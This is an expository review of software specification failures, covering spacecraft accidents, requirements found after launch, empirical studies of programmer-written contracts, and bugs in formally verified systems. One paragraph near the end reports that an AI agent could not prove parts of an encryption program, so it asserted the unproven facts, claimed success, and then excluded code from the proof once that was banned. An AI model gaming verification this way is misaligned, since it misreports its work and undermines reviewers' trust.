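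Prokop classified the four accidents described above as follows.

| Accident | Origin of the error | Missing code | Programming error | Unforeseeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | Sensor input | Yes | No | No |
| Ariane 5 | Code | No | Yes | No |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Data | No | No | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Sensor input | Yes | No | Yes |

Leveson and the inquiry board attribute the Ariane 5 failure to errors in specification and design, while Prokop counts it as a programming error. They differ partly because Prokop deliberately recorded how the software misbehaved, not the root causes. An unprotected conversion that overflows is a clear programming error if we look only at the code. But leaving it unprotected was reasonable for Ariane 4, and the code became wrong when engineers reused it in a faster rocket.

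Prokop also doesn't count Ariane 5 as a case of missing code, which is odd. The engineers had protected four of the seven risky variables, and protecting the one that overflowed would have prevented the failure. Counting it would only raise the share from 40% to 42%, but other classifications may be equally debatable. Prokop describes the categories as subjective, and the teams assigned them knowing how each incident had ended.

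The percentages are shares of known failures. We can't use them to estimate how likely a missing requirement is to cause an accident, because the catalogue leaves out missions that succeeded despite equally incomplete requirements, as well as gaps that engineers found in testing, like those in Lutz's study. The catalogue may also overrepresent spectacular losses, which are more likely to receive a thorough public investigation.

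### Organisation and safety culture

Leveson examined five spacecraft accidents: Ariane 5, the two Mars missions, the loss of a Milstar satellite in 1999, and the loss of contact with the solar observatory SOHO in 1998, after operators had changed its procedures in flight. The technical causes looked very different, but Leveson found much the same organisational problems behind them. People were overconfident about software, no one had clear responsibility for the whole process, and information didn't reach those who needed it. Leveson considers complacency the root of most of the other problems.

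JPL had to deliver Mars Polar Lander for about half the cost of the previous Mars lander. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. Some engineers knew about the false touchdown signal, but the knowledge apparently never reached the people writing the software, so the missing requirement was partly a communication failure.

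Faulty requirements don't explain the Milstar loss well. An engineer entered an incorrect constant in a data file for the rocket's upper stage, which made the software treat the stage's roll rate as zero. The constant belonged to a filter that the satellite didn't need but that engineers had kept for consistency. Before launch, another engineer noticed that the readings were wrong, left a voicemail for the contractor's staff and emailed a supervisor. They never spoke to her directly, nobody was responsible for following up such a warning, and the launch went ahead. A reliable way of reporting problems probably would have helped, though a better specification might not have.

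It is harder to say how much these organisational problems increase the risk, because Leveson looked only at projects that had failed. Successful projects may also have had tight budgets, tired staff and poor communication. JPL's board cautioned against rejecting all of the project's cost-saving methods just because the project had lost the lander. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare these projects with similar ones that succeeded.

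### Whether more detailed requirements would have helped

Missing code was involved in 40% of Prokop's incidents, but it may not always reflect a missing requirement. Prokop doubts that engineers could have written requirements detailed enough to prevent many of these incidents. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first deployment crossed the International Date Line, and their computer systems crashed, disabling navigation and communication. Prokop asks whether someone should have written a requirement for the software's calculations to account for the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem. A list of requirements covering every case like this would be endless.

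Leveson thinks specifications could be much better. Industry standards often discourage or forbid requirements about what software must *not* do, so specifications tend to cover normal operation well but omit much of what should happen when something goes wrong. Leveson also recommends recording the reason for each requirement. For Mars Polar Lander, this would have meant adding a clause explaining that the sensors give false signals when the legs unfold. A programmer who read it would have had a good reason to clear the flag, and a reviewer might have noticed that the ban on early readings was missing from the software requirements.

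That remedy works when someone on the project already knows the relevant fact, as someone did with the lander's sensors. Prokop's realistic testing is more promising for facts nobody has thought about, such as the date line. But engineers still need to know which conditions to reproduce in the test. The Ariane board concluded that a ground test using simulated signals from Ariane 5's expected flight would have exposed the failure. Nobody ran one, mainly because the specification didn't include the trajectory.

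## Requirements discovered only after a system is in use

Before launch, somebody knew, or could have looked up, the facts missing from the specifications for Mars Polar Lander and Ariane 5, but other requirements depend on things nobody can look up in advance. NASA launched the Galileo spacecraft towards Jupiter in 1989, and its large antenna failed to open. Engineers limited the loss of scientific data by reprogramming one of the spacecraft's computers with new compression methods. Galileo wouldn't have needed these methods with a working antenna, so the people who wrote the original requirements had little reason to ask for them.

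Other requirements appear late even though nothing around the system has changed. People often find out what they want by building the system or watching someone use it, and until then even a careful author cannot write those requirements down.

### New requirements after launch

*Operational anomalies as a cause of safety-critical requirements evolution* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2002) is a study of how problems in flight led to new software requirements. JPL's operators file a report whenever a spacecraft does something they didn't expect, whether or not the software has a defect. The study covers the 189 most critical reports from seven missions launched between 1989 and 1999, including Galileo, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander.

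The projects filled in the form differently, so a report qualified if someone had flagged it as a high risk to the mission, if it had the highest criticality rating, or if it had the second-highest rating together with a "must-fix" priority and a significant or catastrophic effect.

Of the 189 reports, 44 led to a change in the flight software. Fifteen of these changes affected only the code and nine only the design. Eleven added a new requirement, and none corrected an old one. (The other nine included repairs to faulty patches and cases with too little information to classify.)

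Seven of the eleven new requirements dealt with rare events. In one case, a pair of redundant units both failed, which overflowed a message queue and made the computer restart. In another, a cloud of debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, which then had trouble working out its position. The other four compensated for hardware that had failed or didn't behave as expected. On one spacecraft, the software had correctly switched off a broken component that had two backups. Engineers then realised that the backups might later fail in a worse way, and that the software would need to be able to switch the first component back on as the least damaged of the three.

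The hardware cases fit Jackson and Zave's scheme well. A domain assumption, such as that a solar panel would unfold, proved false in flight, and the specification had to change for the mission to still meet its requirements. Some of the rare events are harder to classify. Three of the seven involved an overflow, which another analyst might have called a coding error.

Lutz and Mikulski suggest that no old requirement needed correcting because testing had already removed most of the wrong ones. That is plausible, but the 44 changes can't include a fix for a faulty or missing requirement that destroyed the spacecraft, because engineers can only send new software to a spacecraft that survives. Two of the seven spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, were lost.

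The researchers also found it hard to see how a better process before launch could have prevented these late changes. They still recommend thinking through possible failures early, even when the project decides not to build anything in response, because the notes help if the failure happens. In one of the 44 reports, engineers had already written a command in case pressure ever rose too high, so when a valve leaked they only had to send it.

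### Four ways in which requirements come to light

In two later papers, the researchers added pre-launch reports from integration and system testing of NASA's twin Mars Exploration Rovers. They classified every report with a method adapted from IBM, recording what the team was doing when the problem appeared, what triggered it, which part of the system the project changed in response, and what kind of change it was. According to *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski each classified every report separately, then settled their differences in discussion.

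Lutz and Mikulski's definition of "requirements discovery" includes misunderstandings, in which the software met its specification but surprised the people working with it. The table's counts come from *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004), which covers the most test reports. The post-launch breakdown comes from the earlier paper.

| What came to light, and the response | Testing (463 reports) | After launch (189 critical reports) | Example |
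|---|---|---|---|
| New requirement, added to the software | 46 | 11 | A component must wait until a motor has finished its first movement |
| New requirement, added to operating procedures | 3 | 7 | Operators must send only one stream of data at a time |
| Misunderstanding, documents improved | 5 | 3 | A command had an effect that operators didn't expect, and battery power dropped |
| Misunderstanding, nothing changed | 26 | 4 | "Deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover |

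About 11% of the test reports and 10% of the critical reports after launch therefore revealed a new requirement. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the test figure covers reports of every severity from one project, while the post-launch figure covers only the most critical reports from seven projects. In testing, the new requirements came mostly from subtle timing and start-up problems between components, which appear once engineers connect the parts, whereas after launch they came from rare situations and ageing or damaged hardware.

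The largest group of misunderstandings led to no change, which was sometimes a missed opportunity. One tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off, expecting it to reject them, but the unit carried them out when it restarted, as the specification required. Lutz and Mikulski argue that behaviour that surprises a tester could also surprise an operator at a worse time, so the project should at least document it. They can't show that misunderstandings left alone in testing recur in flight, and they note that no project has volunteered to test this. However, one test report described its finding as a "rediscovery".

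Putting a new requirement into a procedure avoids the risk of altering critical software in flight, but it relies on operators remembering the procedure every time. The people who understood the reason for it may also leave during a seven-year trip to Saturn. According to several reports, staff had failed to follow an existing procedure. The researchers therefore prefer a software change where a mistake would have severe consequences.

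Whether a procedure counts as a new requirement depends on how "requirement" is defined. The 2002 paper describes a procedure for recovering commands lost in a software crash, and says the case involved no flight software requirement. The later papers count what appears to be the same incident as a newly discovered requirement. This is closer to Jackson and Zave's usage, in which people, not only software, can meet a requirement.

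### How often requirements change

These figures are shares of anomaly reports, so they don't directly show how fast requirements change, but the launch dates allow a rough estimate. By the time of the first study, the seven spacecraft had flown for a combined 25 to 30 years, which works out at one critical, unplanned software requirement for every two or three years of flight. The full rate must have been higher, because engineers regularly sent new software to the spacecraft before each mission phase, and the researchers deliberately left out requirements that came with these planned updates.

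Lauesen and Vinter's study of a commercial product found a larger share of requirements problems than the spacecraft study did. They examined 200 of the 800 defect reports available a few months after the product's release, and about half involved requirements, according to Lutz and Mikulski. Spacecraft projects probably do more to find missing requirements before release, which would explain part of the difference, but the two studies also counted problems differently. Neither supports a general figure for how much of a specification changes per month or year.

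### Swartout and Balzer on specification and implementation

In the early 1980s some computer scientists held that a specification should be complete before anyone began to implement it. William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued against this in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, a paper in the July 1982 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. Their research group at the University of Southern California was developing a formal specification language, Gist, and tools to help turn Gist specifications into programs, so they were not opposed to specifications themselves.

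They argue that the available technology may force a change in the specification. For example, a stack is a store in which the last item added is the first to come out, and its usual specification sets no limit on the number of items. But a stack stored in a fixed-size array can fill up. The specification then needs a maximum depth, and somebody has to decide what should happen when a user exceeds it.

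They also argue that implementing a specification may lead people to something better than its author had in mind. A programmer adding a search command to a text editor may find an existing pattern-matching routine that also handles wild cards, symbols that stand for any text. Whoever wrote the specification may decide to include this feature too. Including it changes the original behaviour as well as extending it, because the search may now treat an asterisk as a wild card rather than as the character itself.

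Swartout and Balzer develop both points with the example of a controller for a package router. Packages slide by gravity through pipes and two-way switches into bins, and the controller sets the switches. The obvious requirement is that every package should reach its own bin. But friction can make packages bunch together, and a switch can't change while a package is inside it, so two bunched packages with different destinations may have to go the same way. The router holds a package back at the entrance if the previous one was going somewhere else, but the delay isn't always long enough. The specification therefore requires correct routing only where it is possible, and it adds a signal for packages that end up in the wrong bin, which would be unnecessary if the machinery were perfect.

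A more careful author would have considered the stack's maximum depth or studied the router's mechanics first. But to prevent such omissions in general, an author would have to anticipate every technique a programmer might choose, which means doing much of the design in advance. Still, "inevitable" is too strong a word for small, well-understood tasks. An author can finish specifying a sorting routine before writing any code, and is unlikely to learn anything while writing the code that changes the specification.

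Feather (1984), in *Specification and Transformation*, reports similar experience from the same group. He expected turning a specification into a program to require human involvement for a long time, partly because of discoveries made during implementation. He describes a specification as a contract between the person who specifies a system and the person who builds it, and expects this contract to change over time, so it has to be easy to revise.

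### Short cycles, prototypes and users

Iterative development is the practical answer to requirements discovered only after a system is in use. In the older "waterfall" model, a team writes the requirements and specification, then designs and builds the system, and finally tests it against the specification. The Open University's *A philosophical perspective* describes an iterative process in which the team goes back to the problem in every cycle, looks for new requirements and writes new specifications before building again.

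A prototype, a crude version built quickly, can start this process before the real system exists. Feather recommends prototypes because they let the specification's writers check that it says what they meant, and future users check that the system would meet their needs. The Gist group was also building a tool to trace a specification's behaviour without a finished program, and another to pick out the surprising parts and explain them in English.

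Berry and Wing (1984) suggest that prototypes may work for a simpler reason: by the final implementation, someone is thinking carefully through the problem for the second time. The same is true when a team writes a specification first. Teams have produced good software both ways, and thinking the problem through twice may matter more than the method. If Berry and Wing are right, a formal specification is valuable partly because writing it makes the team think through the problem, even if the team later changes much of it. But a prototype also gives people outside the team something to react to.

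Tratt (2024), in *Why the Circular Specification Problem and the Observer Effect Are Distinct*, treats users' reactions as a separate source of change. Designers and programmers usually have to build software in full before they know precisely what it should be, which Tratt calls the circular specification problem. The observer effect occurs when users see the software working and realise that they could use it in an unplanned way, or can't use it in the way they want. People who grade AI output can similarly change their criteria as they read. In Tratt's experience, many organisations prepare only for the first problem and dismiss users' complaints as ill-informed. Some make the opposite mistake and ask users so often that they stop thinking about the design themselves and change it endlessly.

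In *Reframing Requirements Analysis*, Bach (1999) describes software development as an "exploratory and self-correcting dialogue", a view that leaves room for revising a specification as the work proceeds. Bach had earlier worried that someone who judged case by case whether a project needed a clear specification was making excuses for not writing a good one, but came to think that view naive.

### How quickly errors return to the author

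Most everyday software started from an incomplete specification. It works tolerably well partly because somebody noticed the gaps, complained, and got the specification or the program changed. A specification's eventual quality therefore depends on both how carefully its author wrote the first version and how quickly someone who can correct its errors learns of them. No study described here measures this effect directly, but it would explain why similar omissions can be a nuisance in one project and a disaster in another.

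Information about an error can be lost at several points. Mars Polar Lander's designers learned nothing from the landing, and its programmers never heard about the false touchdown signal. When testers misunderstood the rovers' software, their reports reached the project, but staff often closed them without recording anything that would help the next person. A team that releases new software every two weeks could lose information in the same ways.

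Frequent releases help most with problems that users encounter often. Developers may hear about a confusing menu within days. But a failure that occurs only when two redundant units break at once may not happen for ten years, however short the development cycle. Seven of the eleven requirements that JPL's engineers added after launch concerned rare events.

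## The contracts and assertions programmers write

Programmers find errors in a specification sooner if a computer checks it every time the program runs. *Contracts* make this possible. A contract consists of preconditions, postconditions and *invariants* (conditions that an object must satisfy between operations). Programmers write these conditions in the program itself as true-or-false expressions. If a condition is false when checked, the program raises an error identifying it. An *assertion* is a single condition of this kind.

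The programming language Eiffel has always had contracts. Microsoft added them to C# with a library called Code Contracts, and Java programmers can write them in a notation called JML or as ordinary code. Anyone who can write an "if" statement can write a simple contract, so code in these languages shows what programmers specify when specifying is easy.

### A partial and a complete contract

Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012), in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, give an example from EiffelBase, Eiffel's standard library. A list in this library has a cursor that marks a position in it, and the method `merge_right` inserts another list just after the cursor. If the list is b-a-r-t with the cursor on "r", inserting o-n-e produces b-a-r-o-n-e-t. In simplified notation, this is the library's contract:

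```
require
    the cursor is not past the end
    the other list exists
    the other list is not this same list
ensure
    length = old length + old length of the other list
    cursor position = old cursor position
```

The preconditions follow `require`. The second is a *null check*, which tests that a value isn't missing. The postconditions follow `ensure`, where `old` means the value before the method ran.

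The complete contract keeps the preconditions and replaces the rest:

```
modify only the elements of this list
ensure
    elements = old elements up to the cursor
        + old elements of the other list
        + old elements after the cursor
```

The postcondition now fixes every element of the result and its place, and the `modify` line forbids any other change.

The library's code had a bug that only the complete contract could expose. When the cursor was in front of the first element, the method inserted the new list one place too late. Inserting u-n into f-o-l-d should give u-n-f-o-l-d, but it gave f-u-n-o-l-d. Both results have six letters and leave the cursor where it was, so both satisfy the original contract, as would any other six letters.

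### How much code has contracts

In 2006 Patrice Chalin measured contracts in 85 Eiffel projects totalling 7.9 million lines of code. Companies owned more than half of this code, so Chalin gave Eiffel users a script to run, and they sent back only the counts. Assertions made up 4.2% of the lines in proprietary code, 5.8% in open-source code and 6.7% in Eiffel's standard libraries and tools, according to the summary in AdaCore's *Studies of Contracts in Practice* (2014). The participants were volunteers, who may have used contracts more than other Eiffel programmers.

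Contracts were much rarer in C#. In a directory of 44,440 open-source C# projects, Schiller, Donohue and colleagues found 90 that used Code Contracts, or about one in 500 (*Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications*, 2014).

In *Contracts in the Wild*, Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues (2017) sampled projects whether or not they used contracts. They started with the 200 most popular projects on Maven Central, a repository of Java software, and analysed the 176 that had Java source code. They also counted informal contracts, such as code that raises an error when a caller passes an illegal value. All but 16 of the programs had some kind of contract, but the median was only about two conditions per 100 methods, and a few programs accounted for most of the total.

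Programmers who have adopted contracts use them far more. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2014) studied 21 Eiffel, C# and Java projects over more than 7,700 revisions. In 14 of the projects, at least 35% of the public methods had a precondition or postcondition on average, and in seven at least half did. Bertrand Meyer, who designed Eiffel and co-wrote the study, drew the broad conclusion in *New article* that programmers whose language supports contracts "apply them as a matter of course".

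The sample can't support that conclusion, because the researchers included only projects that already had contracts on at least 5% of their code elements. Of 44 Java projects that officially used JML, only six had enough contracts and revisions to qualify. Yannick Moy of AdaCore also checked who had developed the 21 projects and found active supporters of formal specification behind all but the smallest. Moy works on contract-based verification tools, so he isn't a sceptic about contracts. Estler and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say they wanted to study competent use of contracts, which is a reasonable aim but doesn't address this question.

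### Preconditions, postconditions and missing values

Three of the studies counted the different kinds of condition.

| Sample | Preconditions | Postconditions | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 Eiffel projects | 50% | 40% | 7% |
| 90 C# projects | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| 176 Java programs | 99% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The Eiffel figures are shares of assertion lines, and the others are shares of conditions. The Java figures exaggerate the imbalance because Dietrich and colleagues counted every suitable error-raising check as a precondition and left 3,284 assertions unclassified. But even if all 3,284 were postconditions, preconditions would outnumber postconditions by almost seven to one. Estler and colleagues found no such preference among the 21 projects of committed users. Ten had more methods with preconditions, nine had more with postconditions, and two had equal numbers.

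The balance matters because a precondition restricts only the inputs. A postcondition or an invariant is needed to narrow A(x), the set of outputs that a specification admits, and many of these narrow it very little. About 73% of the 43,823 conditions in the C# projects checked only that some data was present, such as that a value wasn't null or that text wasn't blank. Another 18% of the postconditions repeated a line of the method, such as the line that returned its result. In the 21 projects, programmers almost never wrote a precondition or postcondition about *every* element of a collection, which is the natural way to specify that a list is sorted.

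To see whether developers had left much unspecified, Schiller and colleagues ran Daikon on four of the C# projects. Daikon monitors a program as it runs and proposes conditions that were true every time. For all four projects, it proposed more postconditions than preconditions, including many about how a method changes stored data, which the developers had rarely specified.

Dietrich and colleagues suggest that programmers specify expected results in unit tests instead of postconditions. If they are right, code without postconditions may still have a specification of its results, but one that covers only selected examples. They also point out that popular libraries have many unknown users. A failed precondition shows that the caller made the mistake, so the library's maintainers don't have to investigate it.

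The share of assertions that are null checks also depends on the language. Chalin found that null checks made up 35% in Eiffel, while the average for the C# projects was 66%. AdaCore notes that Ada programmers can rule out null values when they declare a variable's type, so they don't need to repeat the check in every contract. In C#, null checks may take up time that programmers would otherwise spend on more informative conditions.

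### Changes over time and under inheritance

Programmers don't seem to abandon contracts as their programs grow. Between the first and last versions that Dietrich and colleagues examined, the number of methods in the median program grew by 68.5%, while the median number of conditions per method stayed almost the same. Estler and colleagues likewise found that the share of methods with contracts was stable, except during major redesigns. They also found that programmers changed a method's body much more often than its contract.

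They see this as good practice because the promise to callers stays stable while the implementation can change. But a weak contract is also stable, because it requires so little. Programmers could rewrite `merge_right` many times without touching the null check. Running the checks doesn't fully prevent contracts from going out of date either. The checks raise an error when new code does something the contract forbids, but they can't detect that the new code should meet an extra condition nobody has added.

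Changing a contract can break other people's programs. Dietrich and colleagues found 2,777 cases in which a new version of a Java program had a stricter precondition, so calls that used to work might fail. A minor update to the logging library slf4j removed the guarantee that one of its methods would never return null.

Inheritance creates a similar problem within a single program. A programmer can define a class and then a *subclass* that replaces some of its methods. Code written for the original class should also work with the subclass, so a replacement method may accept more inputs than the original but not fewer. This rule is part of *Liskov's substitution principle*. Dietrich and colleagues compared the contracts on original and replacement methods and found 1,242 cases where the replacement had a stricter precondition, meaning it accepted fewer inputs, and only 40 where it had a weaker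 one. In the database library Hibernate, one method accepts a negative offset in the general class but raises an error for it in the subclass for Ingres databases. The general method's documentation doesn't mention that a negative offset might raise an error.

Some of the 1,242 cases are not mistakes. Some programs raise errors to return ordinary information, and in other cases the original method may already have failed on the same inputs without an explicit check. The cases are therefore possible violations, and the researchers examined only some of them closely.

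### Contracts inferred from running programs

*A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) ran the contract-inference tool Daikon on 25 Eiffel classes from standard libraries, student work and other sources. Daikon produced more than 19,500 conditions. About a third were wrong or irrelevant, but the tool found around five times as many relevant conditions as the programmers had written. It recovered only about 60% of the programmers' conditions, so neither source could replace the other.

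Schiller and colleagues attribute many of the irrelevant conditions to the program that connected Daikon to Eiffel. A better connection would not solve a deeper problem, which Meyer describes in *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017). A contract should state what the code is supposed to do, whereas a tool can only infer what it does. If Daikon watched `merge_right` insert a list at the front, it could learn the bug as a rule. (Language models can also generate postconditions, and they can use comments and names as clues to the intent.)

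Schiller and colleagues gave two C# developers a tool that could remind them of things they had forgotten to specify. It displayed the conditions Daikon had inferred for their own projects and let them add each one with a click. In about an hour, one developer added 13 conditions, 11 of them null checks, and the other added 35, 25 of them null checks. The tool had offered more informative conditions, but both developers used contracts for much the same purposes as before. One also accepted a precondition that a piece of text must always have the same value, which was true in the recorded runs but wrong as a rule.

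### Whether complete contracts find more bugs

In the 2012 study that describes `merge_right`, Polikarpova and colleagues measured what complete contracts add. They took 21 classes from EiffelBase, which Eiffel programmers had used for more than 20 years, and replaced the postconditions and invariants with mostly complete ones. They didn't change the code, and they changed the preconditions of only 12 methods, where they had to rule out circular trees. An automatic tool then called the methods with random inputs and reported any broken contract. The tool tested each class in 30 sessions of 80 minutes with the old contracts and 30 with the new ones.

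The tool found 48 genuine faults in the code with the original contracts and 103 with the stronger ones, for a total of 110 different faults. Sixty-two appeared only with the stronger contracts. Seven appeared only with the originals, mostly because the new preconditions excluded the inputs that had triggered them. The library's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 as bugs to fix. One fault made two sets with the same elements count as different if the elements were stored in a different order. The original postcondition for comparing sets required that equal sets have the same size, but not that sets with the same elements be equal.

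Testing also exposed 15 contracts in the original library that rejected correct behavior. The library probably had more specification errors than these, since a contract that is too weak doesn't make a test fail.

Writing the stronger contracts took one person about a month, plus a week of trial runs to correct them. The researchers calculate that this work found about four faults per working day, but that figure includes faults the original contracts would have caught anyway. The 62 new faults alone come to between two and three per day. The contracts grew from 0.20 to 0.46 times the size of the code. For comparison, the paper cites 0.4 to 1.0 lines of test per line of code in projects that write tests first, and 1.5 to 9 units of specification per unit of code for full proofs.

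These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. The people who wrote the contracts had invented the method, and lists, sets and trees have simple mathematical descriptions. For a payroll system, which has no such description, someone would first have to find out what it should do. Postconditions are also unusually valuable in automatic testing, because the tester has no other way to detect a wrong result.

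### Assertions and defects

In *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues examined whether code with more assertions has fewer defects, using 69 popular C and C++ projects. They counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained words such as "fix". After adjusting for the amount of code and the number of developers, they found that functions with assertions had slightly fewer defects.

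The researchers later discovered that their software had often assigned changes to the wrong function, for example by crediting the addition of a new function to the one above it. *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, by Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, repeated the analysis with a corrected tool and better detection of bug fixes. Functions with assertions now had slightly *more* defects, reversing the earlier result. The effect was tiny in both analyses, and the researchers concluded that there was no evidence that assertions affect defects in general. In functions with few developers, assertions explained about 2% of the variation in defects, and functions with assertions again had more defects.

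Even a strong correlation would not show how assertions affect defects. Programmers may add assertions to code they already consider risky, which would make assertions look harmful. They may also add one while fixing a bug, in which case the defect came first. About 22% of the changes that added assertions were bug fixes, although the share among all changes was similar. An assertion can also reveal a bug that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which raises the defect count. On the other hand, developers who had written more of a function were more likely to add assertions to it, and their familiarity with the code might itself prevent bugs.

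The EiffelBase experiment avoids most of these problems because the same code ran with both sets of contracts. It shows that stronger contracts expose more of the faults already in a program, but it can't show whether programmers who write such contracts make fewer mistakes.

### Lack of skill or lack of reward

Most programmers may omit complete contracts because they can't write them or because they see little benefit. Schiller (2014) observes in *Reducing the Usability Barrier to Specification and Verification* that formal specifications take more effort and skill than informal ones, though only some of the effort is unavoidable. The C# notation for contracts made even modest postconditions long and hard to read. One of the two developers in the case studies didn't know that Code Contracts came with a tool for checking contracts without running the program.

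But people other than senior researchers can learn to write complete contracts. Polikarpova and colleagues asked a bachelor's student to write them for nine C# classes. The student spent eight hours learning the method and about 50 hours applying it, and the researchers judged the contracts to be about as correct and complete as their own. This was only one student, working on textbook data structures, but it suggests that training could remove part of the barrier.

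The developer who added 13 conditions gives more direct evidence that reward matters. The tool had already written the conditions, so the developer didn't need the skill to write them, but still declined some valid ones, saying that contracts belonged only on public methods, slowed the program down and cluttered the code. When the interviewers asked, the developer said that being able to switch off the checks would make no difference. Schiller and colleagues think that leaving contracts off private methods conflicted with the developer's own aim of finding bugs in code that runs several tasks at once, since those contracts would help to locate the bugs.

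Programmers also seem to write more informative contracts when another tool uses them. Among the four C# projects that Schiller and colleagues studied closely, the two with the richest contracts used them to generate tests automatically or to check the code without running it. Those developers may have liked such tools in general, but it is plausible that using the tools gave them a reason to write more detailed contracts. A null check helps as soon as a caller makes a mistake, while a detailed postcondition does little good if nobody tests against it and the next programmer can guess the intended result from the method's name.

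For ordinary code, lack of reward therefore seems the better explanation, though the evidence comes from few people. Colleagues may not fill every gap, however, since the 62 extra faults in EiffelBase were in a library that many people used and maintained. Polikarpova and colleagues did not measure how often those faults had caused trouble, so the programmers who left the contracts incomplete may still have made a sensible choice.

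## Specification errors in formally verified software

Checking a contract at runtime catches errors only on the inputs somebody tries, whereas a formal proof covers every permitted input. But a proof that `merge_right` met its original contract would have succeeded with the bug still in the code. Verified programs are a good place to look for specification errors because a proof rules out most other explanations for a wrong result.

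### What a proof covers and what it trusts

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes how developers usually verify a system. They specify the behaviour they want and model the operations the program gets from its surroundings, such as sending a message or writing to a disk. A tool called a verifier then checks that the program meets the specification as long as the surroundings behave as modelled. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for the proof to guarantee that the system behaves as intended. It includes the specification, the model of the surroundings (domain assumptions, in Jackson and Zave's terms), the verifier, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

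A proof covers only the properties that someone has stated. Philipp (2026) points out in *The Prover Is the Judge* that an encryption program can compute every answer correctly and still reveal a secret through how long it takes to run.

The proof may also be about something other than the program people run. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) describes a contract for the Ethereum blockchain whose verification team proved a pseudocode version correct instead of the contract itself. Developers can close this gap with a second proof. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a model of some balance checks, followed by a proof that the C++ function was equivalent to the model.

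Most proof languages let a developer declare a step true without proving it. Philipp had AI agents write and verify security software. When one agent couldn't prove parts of an encryption program, it declared the missing facts true and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the practice. The agent excluded code from the proof in many places instead.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

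Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers follow a set of rules, called a protocol, to agree on what the data is. These protocols are hard to implement. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single machine. Chapar is a data store with a weaker guarantee, that anyone who sees an update can also see the earlier updates it depends on.

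The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and caused other problems that a real operating system might. They also checked each system for bugs found in the others or in unverified systems. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months.

| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
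| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Layer between verified code and its surroundings | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's protocol relied on a network that never loses or repeats messages, but the code sent them over UDP, which can do both. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old, and a lost message could permanently hide an update from a server's users. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

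One of Verdi's crashes did occur in code generated from verified code. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The proof was still valid because it didn't model stack memory.

Two of the tool bugs together made the build tool report that any program had passed verification, including one that asserted "false". IronFleet's download included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on starting. The verifier then printed one message reporting zero errors and another reporting the crash, but the build tool read only the first.

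The specification bug in Chapar was in an example photo-sharing program. An assertion in the program was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. Instead, the assertion repeated the condition of the "if" statement around it, so it was always true.

### The IronFleet specification

IronFleet's specification didn't require servers to ignore repeated requests. Suppose a client asks the servers to add one to a counter. They do so, but the reply gets lost, and the client sends the request again. If the servers treat the second message as a new request, the counter goes up by two. IronFleet's programmers had prevented this anyway, by numbering each client's requests and having the servers ignore repeats.

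Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch off the protection, and the modified program still passed verification. They also gave a machine-checked proof that the specification allowed a single operation to leave the counter in any state.

IronFleet's developers confirmed the facts but disputed that this was a bug. They had intended to prove *linearizability*, the guarantee that a group of servers behaves like one machine handling requests one at a time, and in their view this doesn't include ignoring repeated requests. An application running on IronFleet could ignore them itself. The developers already knew the specification left this out, and they added a comment to the code to make the omission clear.

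Both positions are defensible under the definitions used earlier. The specification is underdetermined, and whether it is also too weak depends on whether the library or the application is supposed to handle repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues argue that application developers generally expect a library like this to do it. Their best evidence may be that they missed the omission themselves at first, despite studying the specification closely.

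Neither of the two specification bugs made a server return a wrong result. IronFleet's programmers knew what such a system should do, so they had written the protection even though the specification did not require it. The omission would have mattered if a later programmer had removed or broken the protection and relied on the verifier to catch the mistake. CertiK's *The Move Prover* describes a similar case with a blockchain contract. The company deliberately put a bug in the code, the code unexpectedly passed verification, and the fault turned out to be in the specification.

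### Compilers, runtimes and proof checkers

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. Yang and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, according to Fonseca and colleagues. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* notes that the CompCert bugs were all in its unverified parts.

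A test in April 2026 gave much the same result for a program written by AI. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a compression library, in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of their main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (On its own, this would be too weak a definition of compression, since two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it. The library's proofs cover parts of the compression format as well.)

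In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, another AI agent tested the library with 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it crashed the program with a 156-byte archive whose header listed several exabytes of data, because nobody had verified the code that reads archive headers. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs and that every proof about a Lean program assumes is correct.

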